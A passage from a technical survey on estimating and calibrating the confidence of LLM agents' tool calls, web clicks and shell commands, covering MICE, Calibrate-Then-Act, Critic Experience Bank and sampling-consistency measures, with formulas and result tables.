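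Once the model has written a tool call, MICE (model-internal confidence estimation) decodes a string from each layer before the last. It measures how similar each string is to the final call using BERTScore, which compares two texts through the internal representations of a separate language model. A model with 32 layers yields 31 similarity scores. A small classifier takes these scores and the raw confidence and returns the probability that the call is right. The raw confidence is the product of the token probabilities in the call, leaving out the fixed formatting that appears in every call and only adds noise.

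One version of the classifier is a logistic regression,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + w₁m₁ + … + w₃₁m₃₁ + b))

where s is the raw confidence, mᵢ the similarity at layer i and wᵢ its fitted weight. Without the similarity terms, this is Platt scaling. With them, two calls with the same raw confidence can get different probabilities, so the ranking can change. The other version is a random forest, which averages 1,000 decision trees and can also pick up combinations, such as a similarity that matters only when the raw confidence is high.

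The similarities are not a strong signal by themselves. The decoded strings look random in roughly the first two thirds of the layers and approach the final call only after that. At some layers, correct calls have slightly higher similarities than incorrect ones, and the classifier has to combine many of these small differences.

### Expected tool-calling utility

Besides calibration, Subramani and colleagues measure what an agent gains when it uses the confidences to decide which calls to execute. In general, this requires four values, one each for executing a right call, executing a wrong one, withholding a right one and withholding a wrong one. They simplify by giving 1 for executing a right call and 0 for withholding any call. That leaves one number to choose, the loss from executing a wrong call. As in the introduction, a threshold τ corresponds to a loss of τ/(1 − τ), so that

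utility(τ) = (1/n) · Σ [yᵢ − (1 − yᵢ) · τ/(1 − τ)]

where n is the number of all proposed calls, yᵢ is 1 for a right call and 0 for a wrong one, and the sum runs over the calls with a confidence above τ. This is the expected tool-calling utility. If the software executes five of ten calls and four of them are right, the utility is 0.3 when a wrong call costs 1, and −0.5 when it costs 9. An agent that executes nothing scores 0 at every threshold.

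The simplification leaves out that a withheld call still takes time, and that a clarifying question to the user may be easier to ask when the withheld call was right. It also leaves out that the loss varies from tool to tool. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge both points and use average values.

### What MICE added to recalibration

The test data come from STE, a synthetic collection of English requests that call for 50 different APIs (interfaces for using a program's functions). GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, generated the reference calls by trial and error. Subramani and colleagues trained the classifiers on 1,500 requests, 30 for each API, and tested them on 750 others. The calls came from three small Llama models with 3 or 8 billion parameters, each prompted with eight similar solved examples.

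Besides the raw confidence, they tested two ways of recalibrating it. The histogram method divides the scale into 25 bins and returns the share of correct calls in the bin containing the raw confidence. Kernel regression does much the same with smooth weights instead of bins. They also ran Platt scaling, as the logistic version of MICE without its similarity terms. The table gives the results for Llama3-8B, with the threshold for each cost level in brackets. The calibration error is a variant of ECE that uses smoothing instead of bins.

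| Method | Calibration error | Utility, low cost (0.1) | Utility, medium cost (0.5) | Utility, high cost (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.184 | 0.351 | 0.015 | −0.323 |
| Histogram | 0.041 | 0.356 | 0.033 | 0.000 |
| Kernel regression | 0.039 | 0.356 | 0.027 | 0.000 |
| Platt scaling | 0.037 | 0.356 | 0.035 | 0.000 |
| MICE, logistic regression | 0.037 | 0.356 | 0.055 | 0.000 |
| MICE, random forest | 0.040 | 0.356 | 0.100 | 0.024 |

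All the fitted methods are about equally well calibrated, so calibration error is not a reason to prefer one of them. When the penalty for errors is low, the choice of method hardly matters, because executing nearly every call is close to the best policy. The methods that score 0.356 seem to execute every call, since their scores are identical. If so, about 42% of the calls were right.

When errors are heavily penalized, acting on raw confidence greatly reduces utility. For the smallest model, Llama3.2-3B, the loss was 1.528 per proposed call. Recalibration brought utility to exactly 0, almost certainly because no calibrated confidence exceeded 0.9 and the software executed nothing. The agent from the earlier example would also execute nothing, since its calibrated confidence could not rise above 0.70.

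Only the random forest achieved positive utility at the highest stakes. Its average of 0.024 per call amounts to 18 units over 750 calls, which could come from 27 right calls and one wrong one. Knowing which calls were right would have yielded about 0.42 per call, so the forest achieved roughly 6% of the possible utility. At medium stakes it achieved about 24%, compared with 8% for Platt scaling. Its advantage over the histogram and kernel methods was statistically significant for all three models at medium stakes, for two at high stakes, and for none at low stakes.

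The same absolute utility can be good for a weak model and poor for a strong one, so it is useful to compare utility with the best achievable result. *The ACUTE Protocol*, a later paper on estimating confidence from a model's activations, proposes a metric based on this comparison, called expected utility renormalized by the oracle. The paper applies its estimators to tool calls, multiple-choice questions and summaries of scientific documents, using six models from four families.

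The raw confidence is the most important input to MICE, with about three times the weight of any other feature in the random forest and twice the weight in the logistic regression. The later layers contribute most of the rest. With the raw confidence and only the second half of the layers, the forest scored 0.097 at medium stakes, nearly as much as with all of them. But with the raw confidence alone, it scored −0.037, and its calibration error of 0.186 was no better than before any correction. This is probably because deep trees with a single input fit noise in the training data. Their output doesn't have to rise with the raw confidence, so they can also change a ranking that Platt scaling would have preserved.

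The best method also depends on how much past data is available. Kernel regression did best with up to 150 labelled calls but did not improve with more. A random forest trained on 300 calls did better than kernel regression trained on all 1,500. An agent with few labelled calls should therefore start with a simple correction such as kernel regression.

A call counted as right in these tests only if it matched the STE reference exactly. As with the recorded web steps in the introduction, some calls labelled wrong may have worked, and the classifier may have partly learned how arguments are worded in the reference. The models were also small and wrong more often than right, so the results provide little evidence about how much the layers would help an agent that gets 95% of its calls right.

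### When a lookup is worth its cost

MICE needs the output of every layer, which providers of closed commercial models don't offer, but recalibrating a stated confidence requires only text. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) uses recalibrated confidence to help an agent decide whether to call a tool. In the main test, the agent can answer a factual question from memory or look it up first. A needless lookup wastes resources but does no other damage, so the decision depends on how much the lookup improves the chance of a right answer.

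The questions come from PopQA, a collection about little-known facts, and the model is Qwen3-8B, a small open model. A right answer from memory earns 1. A right answer after a lookup earns γ, a discount that varies between 0.1 and 0.65 from question to question, and a wrong answer earns nothing. The agent should therefore look the answer up when

γ · p(right after lookup) ≥ p(right from memory)

The model got 22.6% of the questions right when it answered all of them from memory and 57.8% when it did a lookup for each one. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.618, so if nearly all of this error was overconfidence, the average stated confidence was about 0.84. Even at the mildest discount, a lookup is worth only 0.65 × 0.578 ≈ 0.38 on average, so a program that applied the rule to the stated confidence would almost never look anything up.

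Ding and colleagues fitted an isotonic regression on separate questions, and the ECE dropped to 0.029. That drop shows only that the overall level of confidence is now right, since a constant confidence of 0.226 would give about as low an ECE. But correcting the level is enough to change decisions. At γ = 0.5, a lookup is worth about 0.29 on average, which is more than a typical calibrated confidence and much less than a typical stated one.

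The full method puts the calibrated confidence in the prompt, and the model reasons about whether to look up the answer. The table compares this with a model given the same task and costs but no confidence figure.

| Policy | Share looked up | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never look up | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always look up | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model decides without reasoning | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
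| Model decides after reasoning | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Model decides with calibrated confidence | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

A twentyfold reduction in ECE thus raised the reward by 0.010, or 3.5%. With 1,000 test questions, the sampling error of each average is roughly 0.01, so even this small gain is uncertain. Part of the explanation is that the model was already making sensible choices without the number. An agent that ignored the question and looked everything up whenever γ exceeded 0.226/0.578 ≈ 0.39 would earn about 0.26, and the reasoning model earned more than that. (Some of the difference may come from better answers rather than better choices, because the agents reached higher accuracy after a lookup than the fixed policy did.)

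Ding and colleagues also report how often each agent's decision matched the rule. The agent with calibrated confidence matched it most often and looked up more when lookups cost less. The agent without it responded only weakly to cost and tended to answer whenever it had a plausible candidate. The sensitivity to cost is an improvement in behaviour. The match rate is less convincing evidence, because the rule is computed from the same calibrated confidence that only one of the agents saw. A decision that follows this confidence counts as correct even when the confidence is wrong for that question.

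### Whether the model can use the number

The small gain could also mean that the model reasons poorly with probabilities. Ding and colleagues tested this with a puzzle in which one of three boxes holds a prize and the agent knows the probability for each. The agent can commit to a box or open one to check, which multiplies the eventual reward by γ. The best policy is to commit once a box's probability exceeds γ and otherwise to check the most likely box.

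With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and γ = 0.8, committing at once earns 0.6 on average. Checking the first box finds the prize with probability 0.6, for a reward of 0.8. If that box is empty, the second has a probability of 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. This is below 0.8, so the agent checks again. It then knows where the prize is and receives a reward of 0.64. This strategy earns 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.64 ≈ 0.74 on average.

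Qwen3-8B followed the best policy in 94% of 100 such puzzles when it received the probabilities and reasoned before acting. Its average reward was 0.625, against 0.649 for the best policy. When it received the probabilities but had to act without reasoning, it followed the policy in only 20% of puzzles. When it could reason but did not have the probabilities, it followed the policy in only 23%, because nothing else in the puzzle indicates where the prize is. So a small model can turn accurate probabilities into good decisions if it reasons first. On PopQA, the limits more likely come from the estimates themselves and from how little they add to what the model already takes into account.

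A coding task gave gains of similar size. The agent had to read a data file without knowing its column separator, its quotation mark or whether to skip a header row. It could test each property before running its code, but both tests and runs reduced the reward. A small separate network, trained on past files, estimated the properties from the file name and was right 67% of the time, which was about the highest accuracy possible given how the files were generated.

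Giving the agent these estimates raised the average reward from 0.229 to 0.240 without further training, and from 0.259 to 0.268 when both agents were trained by reinforcement learning. Accuracy fell slightly in both comparisons, so the gain came from losing less reward to testing. The trained agent without estimates always ran a test before its first attempt at the code, regardless of how much testing or running code reduced the reward. The agent with estimates sometimes skipped the tests when running code reduced the reward only a little. The benefit shrank gradually as the estimates became less accurate.

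### How a tool changes the probability of success

A calibrator fitted to answers from memory no longer fits once the agent has looked something up. On PopQA, the calibrator's average estimate of 0.226 would be about 35 percentage points too low for answers after a lookup. Ding and colleagues therefore use a second estimate for success after a lookup. Because this estimate is the same for every question, it can't identify the questions on which a search will fail, for example by returning a page about another person with the same name.

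The average improvement also doesn't show how often a lookup turns a right answer into a wrong one. Accuracy could rise from 22.6% to 57.8% with no right answers lost, or with every answer that was right from memory becoming wrong and 57.8% of the questions going from wrong to right. To decide well whether to use the tool on a single question, an agent needs to know its chance of success both with and without it. Low confidence in an answer from memory shows that the agent needs help, but not that this tool will provide it.

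How much a tool call should change confidence depends on the kind of tool. In the file-reading task, a test reveals the true value of the property it checks. An agent with an independent 67% chance of guessing each of the three properties correctly has a 30% chance of getting all three right. One test raises this to 45%, a second to 67% and a third to 100%. A search, by contrast, returns text that may be irrelevant or that the model may misread. An agent that treated retrieved pages like test results would be certain of its answers on PopQA, and 42% of them would be wrong.

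Even a calibrator fitted on tool calls can be accurate on average across tools but wrong for each one. Suppose an agent's calls with a calibrated confidence of 0.8 are split evenly between a calendar, where 95% are right, and a payment service, where 65% are. Across both tools, 80% of these calls are right, so the confidence is calibrated. But with a threshold of 0.75, the software would execute all of these payments, even though their success rate is only 65%. With a threshold of 0.9, it would stop all of these calendar calls, even though 95% are right.

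The MICE classifier has no input that identifies the tool, so it can correct for differences between tools only as far as they show in the raw confidence or the model's layers. On tools left out of its training data, it lost its advantage over simple recalibration. Fitting a separate curve for each tool would correct for these differences directly but requires many more labelled calls. With 30 calls per tool, as in the MICE training data, an observed success rate of 80% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

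## Clicks, taps and shell commands: seven scores for the next step

The calibrators fitted to tool calls need past calls that someone has marked right or wrong, and most clicks and shell commands have no such labels. *Critic Experience Bank*, by Zeng and colleagues, compares seven ways of scoring a proposed action without hand-labelled data. All seven use only information available before the action runs, and they need at most the model's text and token probabilities.

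The actions come from four collections of tasks. Mind2Web contains 1,009 recorded web tasks, and AMEX contains 1,000 recorded phone sessions, from which only the taps are used. In Mind2Web-Live, the agent attempts 232 tasks on real websites, and in InterCode-Bash it attempts 200 tasks at a command line. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 or Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model. For several of the scores, the same model also serves as a critic, rating the agent's proposed action in a separate call.

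### Six scores for the current step

Perplexity measures how unexpected the wording of an action was to the model that wrote it. For an action of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σᵢ ln pᵢ)

and the confidence is 1/perplexity, which equals the geometric mean described in the introduction.

Mean entropy also takes account of the tokens that the model could have written instead. At position i, the entropy is

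Hᵢ = −Σᵥ pᵢ(v) · ln pᵢ(v)

where v runs over all possible tokens. The confidence is exp(−H), with H the average over the positions. A position with two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69. If a command has one such position and two with no uncertainty, the average is 0.23 and the confidence 0.79. Zeng and colleagues took both scores from Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs estimate uncertainty well in instruction-following?*

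PRO ("probability only") compares several completions. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, designed it for question answering, where it uses the most probable sampled answers to compute a lower bound on the entropy of all possible answers. Zeng and colleagues used a simpler adaptation. They sampled five completions with total probabilities P₁ to P₅ and gave completion k the confidence

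P_k / (P₁ + … + P₅)

This score weights completions by their probability instead of counting how many agree. It tends to produce extreme values, because small differences in token probability multiply over a whole completion. If one completion's log-probability is 4 lower than another's, the less likely one gets a confidence under 2%.

For P(True), the critic judges the proposed action in place of an answer:

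P(True) = p("True" | task, current state, action, question)

For verbalised confidence, the agent writes its action and a probability in the same response. The last of the six scores adds reasoning before the rating. Yu, Shah and colleagues developed this approach in *Uncertainty in Action* (2025) for agents in the game Minecraft, where it improved calibration. They compared confidence in a plan with the success of the whole task, whereas in Zeng and colleagues' version the critic reasons about one proposed action and then rates it from 0 to 100.

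The main results don't test all seven scores on the same actions. Perplexity, mean entropy, P(True), reasoning before rating and the new method share one set of actions, but verbalised confidence and PRO generate their own. A difference between P(True) and verbalised confidence may therefore come partly from the actions.

### Storing past steps with their confidence

The six scores don't draw on the agent's earlier tasks. Zeng and colleagues' own method, the Critic Experience Bank, uses earlier runs as examples in the critic's prompt. Only these examples change, and the model's parameters stay fixed.

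During a run, the critic gives each proposed action a confidence. After the run, a language model reads the whole trajectory and labels every step productive or unproductive. It might label a click unproductive because the agent had to try something else next. The software repeats this five times and takes the majority label for each step. It then stores the task, a summary of the state, the action, the feedback, the label and the critic's original confidence.

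For each new action, the software searches the bank for steps with similar wording in the task, state and action, giving rare words more weight. It retrieves the two most similar productive steps and the two most similar unproductive ones. Suppose the agent proposes to click "Apply" on a page of hotel filters. One retrieved step might be a click on "Apply" that shortened the list. Another might be the same click on a page where no filter was set, which the critic scored at 0.9 but which was labeled "unproductive". The critic's instructions are to give more weight to steps from similar states and to correct for past scores that disagreed with the label, in this case by lowering its confidence. The critic also sees the earlier steps of the current run and a warning if the action repeats a recent one.

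The bank starts empty and receives new records only after a run ends, so later events in a run can't influence the confidence in its earlier steps. The labels come from a language model, not from the reference data used for evaluation.

### Results on recorded web tasks

The table shows results for GPT-5.4 on Mind2Web, where 19.4% of the agent's steps matched the human annotator's action. The last row, calculated from that base rate, shows a confidence of 0.194 for every step.

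| Score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.707 | 0.691 | 0.340 |
| Mean entropy | 0.710 | 0.689 | 0.322 |
| PRO | 0.205 | 0.229 | 0.589 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.500 | 0.472 | 0.502 |
| P(True) | 0.396 | 0.394 | 0.623 |
| Reasoning before rating | 0.459 | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| Critic Experience Bank | 0.176 | 0.206 | 0.704 |
| Flat 0.194 | 0 | 0.156 | 0.5 |

Verbalised confidence was no better than guessing at ranking these steps, although Tian and colleagues had found it better calibrated than token probabilities when models answered questions. The Critic Experience Bank had the lowest ECE and highest AUROC of the seven scores. It was best or tied for best on all three measures in all twelve combinations of model and task collection. Its lead was sometimes small. On AMEX with GPT-5.4, for example, its AUROC was 0.776, compared with 0.765 for reasoning before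 rating.

However, the Critic Experience Bank has a worse Brier score on Mind2Web than the flat confidence. Among the other combinations, it beats the flat confidence only on AMEX with Qwen3-Next (0.234 against 0.242). The flat confidence needs some labelled steps to learn the base rate, and the Critic Experience Bank is meant for settings without such labels. But its probabilities are still too far off to use directly with a threshold derived from costs. Since its ranking carries information, a Platt curve fitted on a few hundred labelled steps might correct much of this. Fitting such curves to the six rival scores with the language model's own labels would show how much of the improvement in ECE requires retrieval.

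PRO, by contrast, may have a low ECE on Mind2Web (0.205) because it gives almost every step a confidence near 0 and most steps there are wrong. On AMEX, its ECE and Brier score were both about 0.69, close to the share of right steps, which is the pattern that confidences near 0 would produce.

The ECE and Brier score of P(True) are also nearly equal, at 0.396 and 0.394. The two measures coincide when every confidence is 0 or 1, so most P(True) values were probably near 0 or 1. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) got a different result with models that had no further training on human preferences. Without solved examples, these models' P(True) was poorly calibrated but typically close to 50%. They also found that training on human preferences distorted a model's probabilities, and that a single adjustment to the spread of the distribution largely corrected this on several tests.

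### Why perplexity ranked wrong clicks higher

Perplexity did worse than guessing on these steps, with an AUROC of 0.340. Its ECE implies an average confidence of about 0.9, so the model assigned high probability to nearly all its actions.

Much of an action's text is predictable whatever the agent decides. *Ponder & Press* (2024) reports that answering "CLICK" at every step of Mind2Web scores over 80% on the operation-type measure. Choosing the element is harder, and averaging over tokens can hide doubt about that choice. Suppose an agent picks an element with probability 0.3, then copies its long description from the page in 19 tokens, each with probability 0.99. The geometric mean is 0.93. A choice with probability 0.8, followed by only two such tokens, gets 0.92. The more doubtful choice ranks higher because its description is longer. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration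 in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the maximum entropy over tokens as an alternative to the mean, which would still show a single doubtful choice.

Dilution alone would push the AUROC towards 0.5, not below it. The ranking reverses only if wrong actions are also more predictable than correct ones. This could happen if wrong actions more often have long descriptions or repeat earlier actions, which are easy to reproduce because their text is already in the prompt. Zeng and colleagues did not test these explanations. Labels that reject valid alternatives are unlikely to be the cause, because the AUROC fell further, to 0.317, when a language model judge relabelled the steps.

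The reversal also depends on the task. Reversing GPT-5.4's perplexity score would give an AUROC of 0.660 on Mind2Web, better than P(True), but would lower it from 0.683 to 0.317 on AMEX. Choosing the right direction therefore requires labelled steps from the same task. On Mind2Web-Live, GPT-5.4's AUROC of 0.368 is hard to interpret because the provider returned no token probabilities for 46% of the steps, and Zeng and colleagues filled in 0.5. GPT-4.1 had no missing probabilities there, and its AUROC was 0.637.

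### What the bank adds

Zeng and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and scored the same Mind2Web steps again.

| Version | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.176 | 0.704 |
| Without the repetition warning | 0.193 | 0.695 |
| One labelling pass instead of five | 0.204 | 0.676 |
| Random records instead of similar ones | 0.218 | 0.682 |
| Productive examples only | 0.241 | 0.671 |
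| No bank | 0.318 | 0.672 |

Even without a bank, the critic had a higher AUROC (0.672) than any of the six rival scores. Adding the bank raised the AUROC by only 0.032 but nearly halved the ECE. Most of the critic's advantage in ranking therefore comes from the rest of its prompt, such as the feedback on earlier steps of the run, while the bank mainly corrects the level of confidence.

Unproductive examples matter for both ranking and calibration. With productive examples alone, the ranking was no better than without a bank, and the ECE was 0.065 higher than with the full method. A plausible click resembles many clicks that worked, so examples of success do little to lower the critic's confidence in it. Random records also lowered the ECE, from 0.318 to 0.218, which suggests that part of the benefit comes simply from showing an overconfident critic that many steps fail.

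Zeng and colleagues tested how quickly the benefit builds up by running a stream of 150 Mind2Web tasks in five random orders, starting with an empty bank. At first, the critic's ECE was about the same with and without the bank. Over the whole stream, it was 0.142 lower with the bank. The table shows the same gap for the full collection, so most of the benefit seems to come within the first 150 tasks.

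Replacing the language model's labels in the bank with the reference labels lowered the ECE only from 0.176 to 0.169 on Mind2Web. The model's own labels had already achieved 95% of the gain that reference labels gave over having no bank. On AMEX, they achieved 61%. Both datasets are recordings, however, so the page that follows a step is the one the human annotator reached, whatever the agent proposed. This can make a mismatch with the reference easier to detect than it would be from a live website's feedback.

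Retrieval makes the prompt moderately longer. Four retrieved records take up 644 of about 2,060 tokens. Retrieving ten lowers the ECE to 0.169 but increases the prompt to nearly 3,000 tokens.

### Which steps count as right

On Mind2Web, a step matches the reference if its operation type and page element are the same as the annotator's. In *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents*, Röder, Juneja and colleagues (2025) give the example of a shopper filtering for black shoes in size 10, who can apply the two filters in either order, though only the recorded order counts as correct. Röder and colleagues added alternatives by looking for elements that appear in several steps of the same task. This catches changes of order, but not a different route to the same result. *ScribeAgent* (2024) describes a web agent that clicks on a text field before typing in it, while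 the Mind2Web reference is to type immediately. A more flexible evaluation raised the agent's task success and its accuracy in choosing elements by 8% on average.

The other collections define a correct step differently. On AMEX, the tap must fall inside the area a human annotator marked. In InterCode-Bash, a command is correct if it raises the task's reward by more than 0.05, or if it ends the task with a reward of at least 0.7 without lowering it. Listing the files in a folder usually doesn't change the reward, so it can count as wrong even when the agent needs the list.

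Mind2Web-Live comes from *WebCanvas* (2024), which checks whether a run reaches certain intermediate states instead of comparing actions with a reference. If only the steps that reach such a state counted as right, 13.7% of steps would be right, and the steps leading there would get no credit. Zeng and colleagues therefore count every step as right up to the last required state that the run reaches, which makes 26% to 30% of steps right. This puts all right steps in a run before all wrong ones, so a confidence score that fell with every step would rank the steps within a run perfectly. A score based only on the step number would have been a useful baseline. In their own experiments, Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat such a score.

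The judge mentioned in the introduction, GPT-5.4, offers a partial check. It sees the action, the reference and the agent's stated reasons. On Mind2Web and AMEX, it agreed with the rules on 74% to 82% of steps, and in most of the disagreements it accepted a step that the rules rejected. But on Mind2Web with GPT-5.4 as the agent, it also rejected 6.6% of all steps even though they matched the reference. That is about a third of the matching steps, which is surprising because the judge was told to accept actions with the same intent as the reference. Its labels therefore differ from the rules in both directions, and some are probably errors.

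For GPT-5.4, the next table compares the AUROC of the Critic Experience Bank with that of the best rival score under both sets of labels.

| Tasks | Best rival, rules | Bank, rules | Best rival, judge | Bank, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | 0.623 | 0.704 | 0.699 | 0.835 |
| Mind2Web-Live | 0.608 | 0.764 | 0.627 | 0.667 |
| AMEX | 0.765 | 0.776 | 0.776 | 0.800 |
| InterCode-Bash | 0.595 | 0.635 | 0.639 | 0.694 |

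The bank still leads in ranking in all twelve combinations of model and task collection when the labels change, but the size of its lead changes. On Mind2Web-Live, the lead shrinks from 0.156 to 0.040, as would be expected if part of it came from the position of steps in the run. The bank does not always lead in calibration. With GPT-5.4 on Mind2Web-Live, verbalised confidence has a slightly lower ECE than the bank under the judge's labels (0.188 against 0.199).

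On Mind2Web, by contrast, the bank scores much better with the judge's labels. Its ECE falls to 0.076, and its Brier score of 0.159 now beats the 0.217 of a flat confidence. This may be partly because the bank's own labels also come from a language model with similar instructions, so the critic learns a standard close to the judge's. Sharing the same underlying model can't be the whole explanation, because the bank's AUROC was also high, at 0.828, with Qwen3-Next as critic and labeller.

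*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) has the agent predict whether the whole run will succeed, and uses no step labels. It argues that the correctness of a single step is ill-defined when many paths lead to success. The success of a run is easier to label, but a low predicted probability of success doesn't show whether the problem is the proposed click or an earlier one.

### Holding back, correcting and retrying steps

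Zeng and colleagues used the reference labels again to test usefulness on Mind2Web. In the introduction's example of selective execution, holding back half the steps raised the share of correct ones from 19.4% to 28.8% with the bank and to 23.4% with reasoning before rating. A perfect ranking would have reached 38.8% by keeping every correct step in the remaining half. The bank's ranking kept about three quarters of the correct steps, but 71% of the steps it let through were still wrong. On Mind2Web-Live, where all scores ranked the same actions in this test, the share rose from 30.3% to 46.8% with the bank and 38.5% with P(True), but fell to 29.4% with verbalised confidence.

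They also simulated a reviewer who corrects a fixed number of steps in each task, choosing those with the lowest confidence. A task counts as successful if all its steps are then right. The simulated reviewer never makes a mistake, unlike a real one, and a correction doesn't change the pages that follow.

| Steps chosen by | No corrections | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 2.1% | 4.4% | 9.5% | 20.7% |
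| Verbalised confidence | 2.1% | 4.9% | 11.5% | 22.8% |
| Critic Experience Bank | 2.1% | 5.5% | 12.5% | 23.7% |
| Known errors | 2.1% | 9.8% | 21.2% | 34.9% |

With three corrections per task, success rises from 2.1% to 23.7% under the bank's ranking. Most of this gain comes from the corrections rather than the ranking, since even perplexity, which ranks steps worse than chance, reaches 20.7%. This is probably because three corrections cover most of a short task, whichever steps they fall on. The bank beats verbalised confidence by about nine tasks out of 1,009. If the wrong steps were known, success would reach 34.9%, the share of tasks with at most three wrong steps.

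Asking the agent to try again needs no reviewer. On 200 Mind2Web tasks, Zeng and colleagues told the agent to reconsider certain steps because a reviewer had flagged them. At first, 18.3% of all steps were right. Retrying the quarter with the lowest confidence from the bank raised this to 23.4%, compared with 19.7% for a random quarter and 23.6% for a quarter made up only of wrong steps. The bank comes this close to the best possible choice partly because more than four in five steps were wrong at first, so it is easy to find a quarter that needs another attempt. Retrying half the steps raised the share to 25.6% with the bank, 21.5% with a random choice and 27.7% with known errors.

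## Repeated sampling: what agreement among proposals shows

Most of the scores for clicks and commands rate a single proposal. Sampling consistency instead measures the share of repeated samples that agree, so it depends on which proposals count as the same. Even with a good rule for matching proposals, the samples can agree on a wrong action.

### Grouping proposals by what they do

Suppose an agent has to delete the file report.tmp from the folder /data, and the software asks it ten times for the next command.

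| Command | Samples | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `rm /data/report.tmp` | 2 | deletes the right file |
| `rm -f /data/report.tmp` | 2 | deletes the right file |
| `unlink /data/report.tmp` | 2 | deletes the right file |
| `rm /data/report.txt` | 3 | deletes another file |
| `ls /data` | 1 | lists the folder |

If the software compares the commands as text, the wrong deletion is the most common proposal, with three samples out of ten. If it groups them by effect, the right deletion has six samples and a confidence of 0.6.

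Semantic entropy measures how widely the samples spread over all the groups:

SE = −Σ_g p_g · ln p_g

where p_g is the probability of group g. It can be estimated by adding up the token probabilities of the samples in the group, or simply by the group's share of the samples. With shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten samples did the same thing and 2.30 if each did something different. Treating the five wordings as five groups gives 1.56, which overstates the model's doubt. Entropy is not itself a probability, so a learned calibrator would have to convert it into one.

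*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed the measure for answers in words, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used it in 2024 to detect false statements. *UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) estimates it as an unweighted average of −ln p_g over the groups. In the example this gives 1.34, because the single `ls` counts as much as the six deletions.

### When two actions count as the same

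A command's effect depends on the environment, so similar text is a poor guide to whether two commands do the same thing. A common measure of string similarity, based on the characters two strings share in order, scores `rm /data/report.tmp` and `rm /data/report.txt` as 89% similar. It scores the first command and its harmless rewording, `unlink /data/report.tmp`, as only 81% similar. Duan and colleagues nevertheless use string matching to compare actions. They argue that agents' actions are usually short and fixed in form, such as keyword searches, and that using another model to compare them at every step would cost too much. Their argument is more convincing for search terms than for file paths.

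Side effects also make proposals harder to group. The command `cd /data && rm report.tmp` deletes the right file but can leave the command line in a different folder, where later commands may behave differently.

Comparing only which tools an agent calls ignores differences in wording, but it also treats the two `rm` commands as identical. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that the final texts of repeated runs match exactly in under 5% of cases, even when the agent called the same tools in the same order. It also finds that ambiguous instructions reduce agreement on tool arguments by 28%. Disagreement can therefore be a reason to ask the user what they meant, rather than a sign that the model can't do the task.

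Another language model can judge whether two runs had the same outcome. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) checked such a judge against the final state of the database in 1,365 pairs of customer-service runs. When the judge called two runs equivalent, it was right 88% of the time, and it recognised 93% of the equivalent pairs. The check left out pairs in which both runs failed, because the database test could not show whether they had failed in the same way. The check therefore doesn't measure how well the judge recognises a shared mistake.

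### Sampling one step or the whole run

Sampling the next command ten times takes ten model calls, and the software doesn't have to execute any of the commands. Rerunning a whole task repeats all its model calls and actions, and every run needs the same starting state. If the first run deletes report.tmp, the second won't find it. A developer can reset a test environment, but can't take back a payment or ask a customer to repeat a conversation for each run.

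Bouchard and Chauhan compared resampling individual actions with rerunning whole tasks, using GPT-4o-mini on 50 simulated airline tasks. Resampling the next action five times at each step, without executing the samples, predicted whether the original run succeeded with an AUROC of at most 0.588. Three complete reruns gave up to 0.647. But only 12 of the original runs succeeded, and the 95% interval for the reruns is 0.46 to 0.81, so the results don't show which approach is better.

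### Repeated runs on factual questions

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested four models as agents on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a collection whose questions require facts from several documents. The agents could search a fixed set of documents, open one or give an answer, so none of their actions changed anything in the world. Each model attempted each question ten times, for 8,000 runs in total.

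Over the ten runs, models produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences, depending on the model. Accuracy was 82% to 87% on questions where a model used at most two sequences, and 41% to 65% where it used four or more. Part of this gap comes from the difficulty of the questions, but that is not a drawback for a confidence score, which should be lower on hard questions.

The best agreement measure for each model predicted wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.78. These figures are somewhat inflated because Mehta selected the measures on the same questions used to evaluate them. In a separate comparison on 100 questions with three of the models, agreement over five runs had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74, compared with 0.48 to 0.55 for verbalised confidence. The share of agreeing answers was not well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.09 to 0.17.

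Mehta also tested giving the majority answer from three runs, and answering only when all three runs agree.

| Model | Accuracy of one run | Accuracy of majority answer | Accuracy when all three agree | Questions where all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
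| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Majority voting hardly helped. Answering only when the samples agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three models, but left about 40% of questions or more unanswered. For Gemini, agreement on the answer was almost useless as a sign of correctness. The number of different action sequences was more informative, so variation in how a model reaches its answers can indicate uncertainty even when the answers agree.

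### Why samples share mistakes

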